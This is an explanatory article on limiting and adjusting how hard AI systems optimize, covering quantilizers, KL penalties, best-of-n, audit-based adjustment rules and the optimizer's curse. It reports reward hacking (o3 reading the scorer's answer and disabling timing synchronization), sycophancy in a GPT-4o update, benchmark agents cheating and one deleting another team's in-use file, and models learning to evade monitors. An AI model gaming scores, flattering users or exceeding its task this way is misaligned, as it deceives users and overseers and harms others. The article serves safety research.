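# Adjusting how hard an AI system optimizes as evidence accumulates during deployment

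## What optimization strength is and why designers limit it

Optimization strength is how strongly an AI system selects its actions for a high score, compared with how it, or a person doing the same job, would ordinarily act. A weakly optimizing system behaves much as usual and does slightly better, while a strongly optimizing one searches for whatever scores highest, however odd. Designers limit optimization strength because the score is usually only a rough measure of what people want, and a hard search tends to find actions for which that measure is wrong. They can set the limit once, before deployment, or let it change during use as they learn more about where the score fails.

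*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI testing organisation METR, describes a plain case. METR asked OpenAI's reasoning model o3 to write a fast kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics processor. A scoring program timed the kernel and compared its output with a known correct answer. o3's code skipped the computation. It searched the chain of running functions for the answer the scorer had already worked out, and returned that. It also switched off the synchronization step that the timing depended on, so the kernel appeared to be both correct and almost infinitely fast. METR then asked o3 ten times whether this plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time.

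The score in this case is a proxy, a number that the system optimizes but that only approximates what people want. The true value is what the user wanted, a kernel that really computes quickly. A base policy is a known way of acting that serves as a reference for measuring departures, and the natural choice here is how competent programmers write kernels. METR pays human testers for high scores on its tasks, and it knows of only one who cheated the way o3 did (though people have simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late). A trick that is very rare under the base policy became routine under selection for the score. On one task o3 eventually cheated in every run METR generated, although its rate across a larger set of software tasks was 0.7%. METR suspects this difference is partly because the model could read the whole scoring function on the tasks where it cheated most.

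Over-optimization means raising the proxy past the point where the true value starts to fall. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what it is meant to measure once people or machines optimize for it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) distinguishes four forms of the law. An update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, is a public example of over-optimization. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which are a useful signal in moderation. But OpenAI conceded, in a statement quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, that the change weakened the influence of the main reward signal. Users liked the new version in comparison tests, and these results outweighed the concerns of testers who found it slightly "off", according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*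 (2025) describes a model that flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI released the update on April 25 and began to withdraw it three days later.

Newer models vary widely in how often they game a score. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, includes a benchmark of 25 scenarios in which agents do ordinary work and could cheat. Google's Gemini 4 Neon, from November 2026, cheated in 8.0% of runs. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that Gray Swan's results ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one run, an agent told to free space in a shared build cache deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using.

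The low figures suggest that developers can remove most of the cheating that a test can detect. It is harder to know whether they remove the rest. METR warns that a model which loses reward whenever a monitor catches it may learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses. This risk is much of the reason to limit optimization strength directly, since a limit keeps rare actions rare without anyone having to recognise which of them are cheats.

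### Three limits and their formulas

All three of the common methods tie the system to a base policy, written π₀ below, where π₀(y) is the probability that the base policy produces action y. The system's own policy is π. The usual measure of the distance between them is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler):

KL(π ‖ π₀) = the average, over actions y drawn from π, of log [π(y) / π₀(y)]

The divergence between the system's policy and the base policy is zero when the two are identical and grows as the system concentrates on actions that the base policy seldom takes. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, and one bit is about 0.69 nats.

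A quantilizer picks at random from the best-scoring fraction q of the base policy's actions. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the design, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes it as a compromise between a human and a maximizer when the base policy consists of the actions people would be likely to take. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives the formal version. Rank the actions by proxy score, and then set

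π(y) = π₀(y) / q for actions in the top fraction q, and π(y) = 0 for all others

A quantilizer ranks a base policy's actions by expected utility and samples from the top fraction q of the probability mass, in proportion to the base policy's probabilities. An action that straddles the cut-off gets whatever probability is left over. With q = 1, the quantilizer imitates the base policy exactly, and as q approaches zero, it becomes a maximizer over everything the base policy might ever do. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base policy, so the expected harm is at most 1/q times the base policy's, provided the harm is never negative.

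The second method subtracts a penalty from the reward. The system maximizes

(average reward under π) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where β, the penalty weight, sets how much the system loses for departing from the base policy. A higher β means weaker optimization. Developers use this objective widely when they train language models on human preferences, with an earlier version of the model as the base policy. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give its exact solution, in which π(y) is proportional to π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) and r(y) is the reward for y. Every action keeps some probability, and the high-scoring ones gain exponentially. The solution also makes plain that β means little by itself: doubling all the rewards has the same effect as halving β.

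Best-of-n sampling is the simplest of the three. The system draws n actions from the base policy, scores them, and keeps the one with the highest score. With n = 1, it behaves exactly like the base policy. Each increase in n raises the expected score and moves the system further from the base policy. The method needs no retraining, so an operator can change n from one request to the next.

Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated games, altered so that the agent received only a proxy for the true reward. In one, a hopping robot was meant to travel but was rewarded for leaning forward. The agent trained purely on the proxy leaned forward and fell over. In a pinball game, the pure optimizer trapped the ball bouncing indefinitely between two bumpers. In all three games, the pure optimizer scored high on the proxy but low on the true reward, where quantilizers did better. With q = 0.01, the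 hopping robot also clearly beat an agent that only imitated, but larger values of q helped little, and in the other two games quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. Limiting optimization therefore prevented the worst failures but was much less reliable at improving on imitation, and the value of q that helped in one game did not help in the others.

### One scale for all three

KL divergence puts the methods on a common scale. A quantilizer makes every action it can take exactly 1/q times as likely as under its base policy, so the logarithm in the definition is always log(1/q), and its average, the KL divergence, is also log(1/q). (The divergence is slightly lower if an action straddles the cut-off.) A quantilizer with q = 1/16 therefore departs from its base policy by log 16, which is 2.773 nats, or 4 bits.

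For best-of-n, the departure is at most log n − (n−1)/n, which is 1.835 nats when n = 16. Researchers long treated this expression as the exact value, but Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. Selection can at most produce the good output every time, a departure of log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula keeps growing as n increases. The bound is close to exact when every output is improbable, as with long passages of text. If no output has a probability above one in a million, the error at n = 16 is below 0.0005 nats.

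Best-of-16 scores lower than the 1/16-quantilizer because the best of 16 random draws falls outside the top sixteenth of actions about 36% of the time, while the quantilizer always chooses from within it.

The penalty method has no such formula, because the departure depends on both β and the distribution of rewards. To compare all three, suppose that one in a thousand attempts under the base policy is a cheat, and that a cheat scores 1 while an honest attempt scores 0.

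| Policy | Departure from base policy (nats) | Chance of a cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 0 | 0.1% |
| Penalty, β = 1 | 0.001 | 0.3% |
| Best of 16 | at most 1.835 | 1.6% |
| Quantilizer, q = 1/16 | 2.773 | 1.6% |
| Penalty, β = 0.145 | 2.74 | 50% |
| Penalty, β = 0.1 | 6.43 | 96% |
| Always cheat | 6.91 | 100% |

The quantilizer and the penalty with β = 0.145 depart from the base policy by almost the same number of nats, but the quantilizer cheats in 1.6% of cases and the penalty method in half. This can happen because KL divergence is an average, so a policy can put nearly all of its departure into a single rare action. The quantilizer cannot, because it makes no action more than 16 times as likely as it was under the base policy. Best-of-16 has the same limit, since an action can be chosen only if it appears among the 16 draws. The example puts the penalty method at a disadvantage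 because honest work earns nothing in it. Where better honest work also scores higher, some of the departure goes there. Still, methods with equal optimization strength in nats can carry different risks, so a limit stated in nats should also specify the method.

The penalty also has to apply to the whole policy. Adding a bonus for common actions to each action's score is not enough if the system then takes the single best action. A system that always takes the same action y departs from the base policy by log(1/π₀(y)), which is infinite if the possible actions form a continuum, as with the angle of a robot's joint. *When to use quantilization* points out that many schemes for mixing imitation with optimization have this flaw, and that their losses are therefore unbounded.

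### Why "good enough" is not a limit

An older idea is satisficing, which means accepting any option that clears a threshold instead of looking for the best one. The reference entry *Mild optimization* explains why this is not enough, using the example of a system whose task is to paint one car pink.

Capping a system's utility does not limit how much effort it puts in. Suppose its utility is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. A second pink car adds no utility, but the world is uncertain, and a plan that succeeds with probability 0.9999 has higher expected utility than one that succeeds with probability 0.999. The system can always raise the probability of success slightly by using more resources, even painting every car it can reach in case one of them fails to count.

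A more careful version puts the threshold on expected utility, so that any plan with at least a 0.95 chance of success is acceptable. A modest plan then qualifies, but so does an extreme one with a 0.99999999 chance of success, and the rule gives no reason to prefer the modest one. Building a second system that maximizes without restraint also qualifies, and may be the easiest option. A satisficer's departure on the KL scale could therefore be anything from zero upwards.

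A threshold still needs a rule for choosing among the options that pass it. If the system draws from the base policy until an option passes, it is a quantilizer with q equal to the fraction of ordinary attempts that would pass. Its departure from the base policy is 2.773 nats if one attempt in 16 passes and 13.8 nats if one in a million does, in which case most of the passing attempts may be cheats. A threshold combined with random choice therefore limits strength by an amount that depends on how hard the threshold is to reach, which the designer may not know. Fixing q avoids this problem. MIRI argues that, in theory, it also deals with the second system, since a quantilizer will seldom hand its work to a maximizer if the base policy seldom does.

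### Who or what may move the limit

Designers must choose the setting for each of these formulas. For quantilizers, *Embedded Agency* raises the question of how to estimate the expected error or choose an acceptable level of risk. The answers may also change once the system is deployed and people observe its behavior. Designers have four options, each of which can be illustrated with a coding agent that uses best-of-n sampling.

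With a constant limit, the designer sets n = 16 before release and it never changes. With an adjustment rule, the designer sets a procedure for changing n before release. For instance, n doubles after every 500 runs that auditors find clean, and drops to 1 after any confirmed cheat. The first doubling, from 16 to 32, would raise the bound on the agent's departure from 1.835 to 2.497 nats. Alternatively, an overseer, a person or group with authority over the system, can read the same audit reports and change n at their discretion, weighing things that no one thought to write into a rule. Under self-set caution, the agent decides how hard to search. It might search through a thousand candidates if it judges the job routine and the scoring sound, or take the first candidate if it judges the opposite.

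In practice, a system may make part of the judgement about how hard it should optimize even when a fixed rule or an overseer sets the level. The rule may use the system's own estimate of its uncertainty as an input, and the overseer may rely on the system's summary of the audit reports.

The arrangements differ in who or what turns evidence into a level of optimization strength, and in how much the optimizing system can influence that step. A constant limit ignores the evidence and leaves the system nothing to influence. Self-set caution can use all the information the system has, including information its designers lack, but it relies on the system to act on that information. In METR's kernel task, o3 produced a plan that went against the user's intention, though it could recognise this when asked.

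## How the right strength depends on what is known

Setting the limit, whether by a designer, a rule or an overseer, requires a way to work out how much optimization the available knowledge supports. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove that a useful level exists even when very little is known. In their model, a system picks a policy, the policy produces an outcome, and a proxy scores the outcome. The system is also penalized for departing from a set of default policies, the ones that look best to someone who knows nothing about the environment or the designer's wishes. The weight on the proxy, λ, is the counterpart of 1/β, so a larger λ means stronger optimization. However little information about the true value the designers can put into the proxy, some proxy with no more than that much information, combined with some positive λ,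 does better on average than the defaults. The theorem, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' law, requires only that the defaults sometimes differ in true value.

They also work out how much information a proxy would need before a highly capable system could safely maximize it without restraint. It would need at least roughly the number of bits that pick out a single acceptable outcome, multiplied by the number of acceptable outcomes the proxy must cover. It must cover many because any particular one is probably out of reach. For a coding agent, an outcome is the whole future record of prompts, data and logs. Writing one down might take terabytes, and the proxy might have to cover millions or billions of them.

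The theorem assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another. This is too pessimistic about human preferences, since someone who objects to one blackout objects to most blackouts. Marklund and colleagues get a similar bound when outcomes fall into clusters that share a value, but they still assume that the value of one cluster reveals nothing about the value of another. The amount of information unrestrained optimization would need is therefore uncertain.

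Goldilocks' law does not give a value for λ. To choose one, designers need something they can measure, and the easiest to measure is how often the base policy does harm.

### Taylor's bound

If action y does harm h(y), which is never below zero, the quantilizer's cap on each action's probability, π(y) ≤ π₀(y)/q, gives

expected harm under π = Σ π(y) h(y) ≤ Σ [π₀(y)/q] h(y) = (1/q) × expected harm under π₀

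Taylor's bound limits the expected harm from a q-quantilizer to 1/q times that of its base policy. MIRI gives the examples of a 0.1-quantilizer, which does at most 10 times as much expected harm as its base policy, and a 0.01-quantilizer, which does at most 100 times as much. The bound holds for every harm function, so nobody has to know the true one. The harm reaches the limit when everything harmful that the base policy ever does lies in its top-scoring fraction q. Taylor also proved that no other method with the same guarantee achieves a higher average proxy score.

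The condition that harm is never negative matters a good deal. Programmers who write comments provide a benefit that a speed score ignores, and a system selecting for speed may stop providing it. Carey extends the bound to such cases. If the base policy's average hidden loss is k, and no action has a hidden benefit above b, the quantilizer's average hidden loss is at most

k/q + b(1 − q)/q

With q = 0.1 and k = 0.01, this is 0.1 when b = 0 but 9.1 when b = 1. The larger figure arises when nine in ten of the base policy's actions each carry an unnoticed benefit of 1 and the top-scoring tenth each carry a loss of 9.1. The benefits and losses nearly cancel, so the base policy's average loss is only 0.01, but the quantilizer chooses only from the top-scoring tenth.

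### From clean trials to a setting

The bound gives an adjustment rule if each decision is counted as either a failure or not, so that the expected harm is the failure rate. If the base policy fails at rate p, the quantilizer fails at a rate of at most p/q. To keep this bound within the user's risk tolerance, α, which is the highest expected rate of harm the user accepts, q must be at least p/α. If α is 0.01 failures per decision, q must be at least 100p.

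Nobody knows p exactly, but trials of the base policy put a ceiling on it. The chance of seeing no failure in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n. After n clean trials, p is therefore below 3/n with 95% confidence, and the rule becomes

q ≥ 3/(nα), or 300/n when α = 0.01

| Clean trials of the base policy | Ceiling on its failure rate | Smallest permitted q | Strength (bits) |
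|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1 (imitation) | 0 |
| 600 | 0.5% | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1 | 3.3 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.01 | 6.6 |
| 307,200 | 0.001% | 0.001 | 10 |

Each doubling of the evidence allows one more bit of optimization. With fewer than 300 trials, the designers cannot show that even imitation stays within the tolerance. After a failure, the system must optimize less hard. One failure in 3,000 trials raises the ceiling on the failure rate to about 4.7/n, so q must rise from 0.1 to 0.16, and it takes about 1,700 more clean trials to bring q back to 0.1.

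These trials could all take place before deployment, in which case the rule merely picks a good constant limit. But decisions made during deployment are worth more. A quantilizer with q/2 chooses from the top half of what the q-quantilizer chooses from, so halving q can at most double the failure rate. If auditors check 600 decisions at the current q and find no failure, the current rate is below 0.5%, and after q is halved it is below 1%. Each further bit then costs 600 audited decisions at any level, and ten bits cost 6,000 instead of 307,200. The saving arises because a strong quantilizer picks actions that seldom come up in trials of the base policy, while its own decisions consist of nothing else. (Ten tests at 95% confidence have up to a 40% chance of at least one error if they are independent. Holding the overall chance to 5% takes about 1,060 decisions per bit.)

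The coding agent that doubles its number of draws after every 500 clean runs follows the same logic. The best of 32 draws is the better of two best-of-16 picks, so doubling the draws can at most double the failure rate. After 500 clean runs the rate is below 0.6%, so after the doubling it is below 1.2%. Conformal policy control, a recent statistical method, also uses data from a safe policy to limit how far a new policy may depart from it.

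*Embedded Agency* objects that a quantilizer lets its operator keep adjusting a setting in a way that seems to improve performance but raises the risk, until the system fails, possibly suddenly. In the earlier example, where one ordinary attempt in a thousand is a cheat, halving q six times from 1/16 raises the quantilizer's rate of cheating from 1.6% to 100%. An operator who watched only the score would see steady improvement.

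With a tolerance of 1%, the strongest permissible setting is q = 1/8. A rule that requires 600 clean decisions before each halving of q, and stops halving for good at the first cheat, has about a 1 in 8,000 chance of going past that setting to q = 1/16. The rule is more likely to be too cautious, with a 45% chance of never leaving imitation and only a 1.5% chance of reaching q = 1/8.

All this assumes that auditors recognise failures and that users can tolerate a few. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that nobody can know in advance at what point a proxy will break down or at what level of capability human control will fail. It concludes that developers need a principled limit with a safety margin, which they could impose by stopping optimization early or by restricting what the model can represent. Small, audited steps remove the need to locate the breaking point when failures are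 minor and visible, but they do not help with a disaster a million times as bad as an ordinary failure. After 3,000 clean trials, such a disaster could still have a probability of just under 0.1% per decision, an expected harm equal to that of up to 1,000 ordinary failures. Reducing that to the tolerance of 0.01 would take 300 million clean trials for imitation alone. Confidence that the base policy causes no disasters must therefore come from other evidence, such as a long record of people doing the same job. For disasters of this kind, a fixed margin makes more sense than a rule based on counting trials.

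### Rewards that are wrong in some states

Failure counts treat every decision alike. Another approach starts from how much of the proxy is wrong. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies agents that learn from a reward signal that is correct in most states of the world and corrupt in a few. In one of its examples, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, making the sensor read the maximum.

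Their agent visits every state, notes the observed reward in each (between 0 and 1), picks at random among the states whose reward is at least a threshold δ, and stays there. Suppose that a fraction c of states is corrupt. Everitt and colleagues also assume that high rewards are common: for any δ, at most a fraction δ of the states has a true reward below δ. At least a fraction 1 − δ of the states then passes the threshold. At worst, all the corrupt states are among them and are worth nothing. The chance of picking an honest state is therefore at least 1 − c/(1 − δ), and an honest state gives at least δ, so

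true reward per step ≥ δ × [1 − c/(1 − δ)]

Raising δ increases the reward from picking a state whose observed reward is accurate, but leaves fewer such states to pick from. The best compromise is δ = 1 − √c, which guarantees a true reward of (1 − √c)². The regret, which is how far the agent's reward falls short of that of an agent that knows everything, is then at most 1 − (1 − √c)². Agents that maximized the observed reward had a regret close to 1 under the same conditions.

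The formula also gives the loss from a threshold chosen for the wrong c. The last three columns below hold the bound on regret.

| Threshold chosen for | δ | 10% really corrupt | 1% really corrupt | 0.1% really corrupt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 10% | 0.684 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| c = 1% | 0.900 | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| c = 0.1% | 0.968 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.06 |

Underestimating corruption does more damage than overestimating it. A designer who sets δ = 0.9, expecting 1% corruption, gives up about 0.05 of guaranteed reward if the true rate is 0.1%. If the true rate is 10%, the designer loses the entire guarantee, because every state that passes might be corrupt, while the right threshold would have guaranteed 0.47. A constant threshold chosen under uncertainty should therefore err on the side of caution. But with the threshold for 10% corruption, the regret bound stays at 0.32 even if the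 rewards turn out to be clean enough to allow a bound of 0.06. An agent that adjusted its threshold as evidence came in could start at the cautious setting and recover most of that difference.

The formula's threshold can perform poorly when its assumptions are wrong. Everitt and colleagues tested three thresholds in a grid of 25 tiles, with one corrupt tile and one, two or four goal tiles worth 0.9. An ordinary learning agent spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile and earned a true reward of at most 0.03. With four goal tiles, the formula's threshold of 0.8 did best of the three, earning 0.77. With one goal tile it did worst, earning 0.05 against 0.38 for a threshold of 0.2. The empty tiles were worth 0.1, so the assumption that high rewards are common did not hold. The same tiles meet all three thresholds in this grid, so the differences must come partly from how the agent learned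 and moved around, which the theorem does not cover.

Everitt and colleagues left open when an agent could adapt the threshold δ by itself as it interacts with its environment. To do so, the agent needs to know c, the fraction of states that are corrupt, but a corrupt state looks to it like an excellent one. They show that an agent can learn the true rewards only if it can check a state's reward from outside that state. People can, however, inspect states themselves and give the agent evidence for adapting δ. If they inspect m states at random and find none corrupt, c is below 3/m with 95% confidence. Thirty clean inspections support a threshold of 0.684, 300 support 0.9, and 3,000 support 0.968.

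### Setting q from the proxy's measured error

Users may not know how to choose a tolerance such as α = 0.01. Jeremy Gillen's 2023 proposal, indexed in LessWrong's *Quantilization*, doesn't require one. Gillen starts from a bound on the proxy's error and chooses the q that makes the worst result consistent with that bound as good as possible.

In the simplest version, designers compare the proxy with people's judgements on examples kept out of training, and find that under the base policy it overstates the true value by k on average. By Taylor's bound, a quantilizer's average overstatement is at most k/q. The true value it can guarantee is therefore

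(average proxy score of the top fraction q) − k/q

and the best q is the one that makes this largest. *When to use quantilization* works through the extremes. If the proxy scores are all about equal, departing from the base policy has something to lose and nothing to gain, so imitation is best. If k is exactly zero, the system can safely take the highest-scoring action that the base policy might ever take.

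Between those extremes, the answer depends on how the scores are distributed. If they are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the top fraction q has an average score of 1 − q/2, and the guarantee is greatest at q = √(2k). An average error of k = 0.02 gives q = 0.2, and k = 0.005 gives q = 0.1. The error therefore has to fall by a factor of four to justify one more bit of optimization, compared with a factor of two under the fixed-tolerance rule. That rule always takes as much risk as the tolerance allows, while this one stops when a further gain in score is no longer worth the extra risk. At k = 0.02, the guaranteed value is 0.8, compared with 0.48 for imitation.

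Gillen's full version replaces the single proxy with a probability distribution over what people might value, and bounds how badly that distribution fits their actual judgements. The best policy is often still a quantilizer, but sometimes it also avoids the highest-scoring options because their estimates are too unreliable. Loose bounds make the method too cautious. For one image classifier, the theoretical error bound was about 16% when the real error was about 1.8%. A bound that loose would make q three times too large in the example above, which gives up about 1.6 bits of optimization.

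The system's beliefs about value stay fixed during deployment, so it cannot become more certain about what people want. Since feedback does not change those beliefs, the system gains nothing by influencing the people who might give feedback. It also does not learn from use where its proxy fails. Designers could restore some of that learning by measuring k again on cases from deployment and issuing a new q. The level would then change only between versions of the system.

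### Why risk builds up over long plans

The discussion so far has considered each decision on its own, but most useful tasks take many steps. Quantilizing each step separately gives a much weaker guarantee than the value of q suggests.

Suppose a coding agent makes 20 edits to a project. At each step, half of the edits a competent programmer might make would slightly loosen one of the project's tests, and these edits score a little higher because the tests then pass more easily. One loosened test does no damage, but 20 leave the program unchecked. A base policy that picks at random from the edits the programmer might make would loosen a test at all 20 steps in about one project in a million. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 at every step always picks from the higher-scoring half, so it loosens a test at all 20 steps in every project. Each choice is at most twice as likely as under the base policy,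 but the whole plan is 2²⁰ (about a million) times as likely. In general, T steps at q multiply the probability of a plan by up to (1/q)ᵀ.

The bound of 1/q still holds if the harm of a plan is the sum of separate harms, each of which depends only on the choice made at that step. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* (Kosoy, 2018) generalizes that case to problems with a finite number of possible situations, where each action changes the next situation. Kosoy's method applies the limit to the policy as a whole and treats the unknown harm as a penalty hidden in the reward. An efficient algorithm finds the best such policy, so this is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization.

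Applying the limit to the whole plan makes it much stricter at each step. Ten bits spread evenly over 100 steps allow a tenth of a bit per step, or q = 0.93, so the system discards the worst 7% of ordinary choices and otherwise imitates the base policy. Allowing one bit at each of 20 steps would require 20 bits for the plan. Under the rule based on clean trials, that would take about 315 million clean trials, each a complete plan carried out by the base policy. A system can make better use of its bits by distributing them unevenly. With ten bits for 100 steps, it could use q = 0.5 at the ten steps where a better choice matters most and imitate the base policy at the other 90, and no plan would become more than 1,024 times as likely as under the base policy.

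The base policy also has to be one that people have reason to trust. Everitt and colleagues considered sampling from all high-reward policies, without a human base policy, and found that this fails if one corrupt state is easy to reach. Many policies then pass through that state and collect its reward, so a random choice among them still leads to the same error. They fix this by giving more weight to policies that draw their reward from many separate states. The fix works in theory, but the agent must first estimate the value of every possible fixed policy, and they describe it as unsuitable for practical use.

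### What the limit costs

Limiting how strongly an AI system optimizes reduces its performance. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind plan for preventing severe harm from advanced AI, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) consider quantilizers and satisficers. They do not expect the benefits to justify the lost performance, because such designs restrict an agent's planning and execution uniformly. They add that nobody has tested most methods of limited optimization in frontier systems. The exception they name trains an agent only on short-term results and uses an overseer's approval in place of long-term results.

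How much a limit reduces performance depends on the task. When the scores of ordinary attempts are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 averages 0.95, so removing the limit could add only 0.05. When ordinary attempts succeed once in a million, the same quantilizer succeeds at most once in 100,000. Lost performance is therefore a weak objection to limits for routine work, but a strong one for the hard problems people most want help with.

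In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Jermyn (2022) also considers the cost of computation. The natural way to build a quantilizer is to draw many outputs from a language model and keep one of the best, but each additional bit of optimization doubles the number of draws. Ten bits take about 1,000 draws, and Jermyn expects that the money would usually be better spent training a larger model for longer. Developers could instead raise performance by prompting the model to write as an extremely capable person, but this changes the base policy, so earlier clean trials no longer count.

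Setting a separate limit for each kind of work answers the part of the objection that concerns uniformity. Suppose an agent has 30,000 clean trials for routine code changes and 300 for changes to a payment system. A single limit has to be strict enough for the payment system, so the agent may only imitate on both. With separate limits, it can use 6.6 bits of optimization on the routine changes while still imitating on the payment system, so it loses performance only where there is little evidence.

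For hard problems, the gain depends on where the evidence comes from. Raising a success rate from one in a million to one in two takes 19 bits of optimization. Justifying this from trials of the base policy alone, at a tolerance of 0.01, would require 150 million clean trials, which is infeasible. Moving up one bit at a time and auditing 600 decisions at each level would take about 11,400 audits, or roughly twice that to keep the overall chance of error near 5%. That is a lot of testing but feasible, provided the limit can change during use. Each decision would still require half a million draws unless developers train a new model to produce the selected outputs directly. The audits also get harder at higher levels, because by the last few the auditors are judging work that almost no one would ordinarily have produced.

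## Would a system with good beliefs need a separate limit?

The limits described so far restrain a system from outside, by tying it to a base policy. A Bayesian would object that a system with good beliefs does not need them. If the system knows how often and how badly its proxy errs, it can calculate each action's expected true value from its proxy score and take the action with the highest expected value. It would then pass over actions with suspiciously high scores without a separate rule, and it would become less cautious as evidence arrived, without anyone having to choose q, n or β.

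These beliefs have to correct for a problem that decision analysts call the optimizer's curse. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, show that the option with the highest estimate tends to turn out worse than estimated, even when every estimate is unbiased, because selection favours options with positive errors. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes a textbook example in which every option is really worth 0 and the estimates have a standard deviation of 1. The best-looking option then falls short of its estimate by about 0.85 on average when there are 3 options and by about 2 when there are 30, so a wider search increases the shortfall.

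### Discounting a score by its reliability

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as evidence and combine it with what the decision-maker believed beforehand. Suppose that the true values of actions follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and that an action's score is its true value plus an independent, bell-shaped error with variance v. Then

expected true value = score / (1 + v)

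An action that scores 10 with an error variance of 9 has an expected value of 1. An action that scores 3 with an error variance of 0.5 has an expected value of 2, so the system prefers it. Suppose a second, independent reading of the first action also gives 10, with an error variance of 1.125. The combined error variance falls to 1, and the action's expected value rises to 5. The system now prefers the first action, so it has become bolder without anyone changing a limit. If the independent readings were all of the original quality, the expected value would be a tenth of the average score after one reading, half after nine, and nine-tenths after 81.

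The discount improves the choice as well as the forecast. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) proves that choosing by expected true value does at least as well, on average, as choosing the top score. The difference matters most when some scores are much less reliable than others. *The optimizer's curse and wrong-way reductions* cites 2012 work by Denrell and Liu on cases where the top scorer is predictably the wrong choice for this reason.

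The blogger titotal, in *The best cause will disappoint you*, simulated a choice among 30 charities whose true effects had a standard deviation of 100 lives saved per million dollars. Half had well-grounded estimates, with errors of about 50 lives, and half had speculative estimates, with errors of about 200. Picking the highest estimate selected a speculative charity 93% of the time, and about 70% of choices between the best-looking charity of each kind were wrong. Correcting for the size of the errors means multiplying the grounded estimates by 0.8 and the speculative ones by 0.2. With that correction, 75% of the choices were right.

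### When waiting is worth more than acting

The same calculation can show that a system should delay an action it cannot undo. In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that keeping an option open has a value of its own when more information is expected.

Suppose a coding agent could permanently delete a store of old files. If nobody needs them, deleting them gains 5 units of value in each of the next two months. If another team needs them, deleting them loses 5 units in each of those months. The agent estimates a 60% chance that nobody needs them, and the other team will give a definite answer after the first month.

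- Deleting now is worth 2 × (0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 5) = 2.
- Waiting for the answer, and deleting only if nobody needs the files, is worth 0.6 × 5 = 3.

The agent should wait, even though deleting now has a positive expected value. It should delete now only if it is more than two-thirds sure that nobody needs the files. If it could restore them later, the best plan would be to delete them at once and restore them if it learned that someone needed them, which is worth 1 + 3 = 4. If no answer was coming, waiting a month would only halve the expected gain. The agent's caution depends on whether it can reverse the action and whether it will get an answer, but a fixed limit on optimization strength doesn't change with either.

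### The objection to acting at half strength

Some people conclude more broadly that uncertainty is a reason to gather information or make a choice, but never a reason to optimize less hard. *When Goodharting is optimal* (Armstrong, 2019) gives an example that supports this view. A robot can move one square left or right each turn. Either the left-hand or the right-hand square gives a reward of 1 per turn, and the robot assigns them probabilities of 50.1% and 49.9%. If it goes left and stays there, it gets an average of 0.501 per turn. If it shuttles between the two, it gets only 0.25, because it spends half its time on the centre square, which gives no reward. Armstrong points out that even someone who cared only about the right-hand square would accept a rule of pursuing the more likely goal, if they had to agree to it before learning which goal that was.

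The robot in this example cannot learn which square gives reward. Rohin Shah notes in a comment that if it could, treating the more likely goal as certain would almost always be a mistake. If the robot could use one turn to ask, it would get a total reward of about 99 over 100 turns, instead of about 50.

A Bayesian system can also tell when another measurement isn't worth taking. In the earlier example, before the first action is measured again, the second action has an expected value of 2 and the first has an expected value of 1. A new reading of the first action with an error variance of 1.125 has about a 6% chance of reversing that order and adds only 0.015 to the expected value of the choice. The system should take the reading if measuring loses less value than that, and otherwise act on what it has.

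This is a good argument against half-hearted work, but a quantilizer limits which plans the system may select, and the system still carries out the selected plan in full. Lowering optimization strength also makes sense when strength itself creates the risk. Strength doesn't create risk if the system's beliefs are correct, because a wider search can then only find better actions. The objection therefore depends on how good the system's beliefs are.

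### Approximate beliefs are another proxy

In the example of the confirmed score, the system expects the second reading to be near 1 after a first reading of 10. A second reading of 10 would be more than six standard deviations away, and under the system's own beliefs, the chance of that is less than one in a billion. Anyone who saw it would suspect that the beliefs were wrong, perhaps because the two readings shared an error, but the formula doesn't account for that possibility and raises its estimate from 1 to 5.

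A real system's beliefs are only approximate, so the expected values it computes are approximate too. Searching hard for a high expected value will turn up actions for which the beliefs are wrong. A reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* objected in the comments that the adjusted figures are also estimates and may have the same problem.

Suppose a coding agent draws n plans from its base policy, with true values spread as before. It believes that every score has an error variance of 1, so it halves each score and picks the plan with the highest result. That belief is correct for 99% of plans. The other 1% happen to be plans that the scoring program evaluates poorly, and their scores have an error variance of 100.

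| Plans drawn (n) | Value the agent expects | True value | Choices that fall on an unreliable plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 6% |
| 64 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 21% |
| 256 | 4.4 | 0.9 | 59% |
| 1,000 | 7.6 | 0.2 | 96% |

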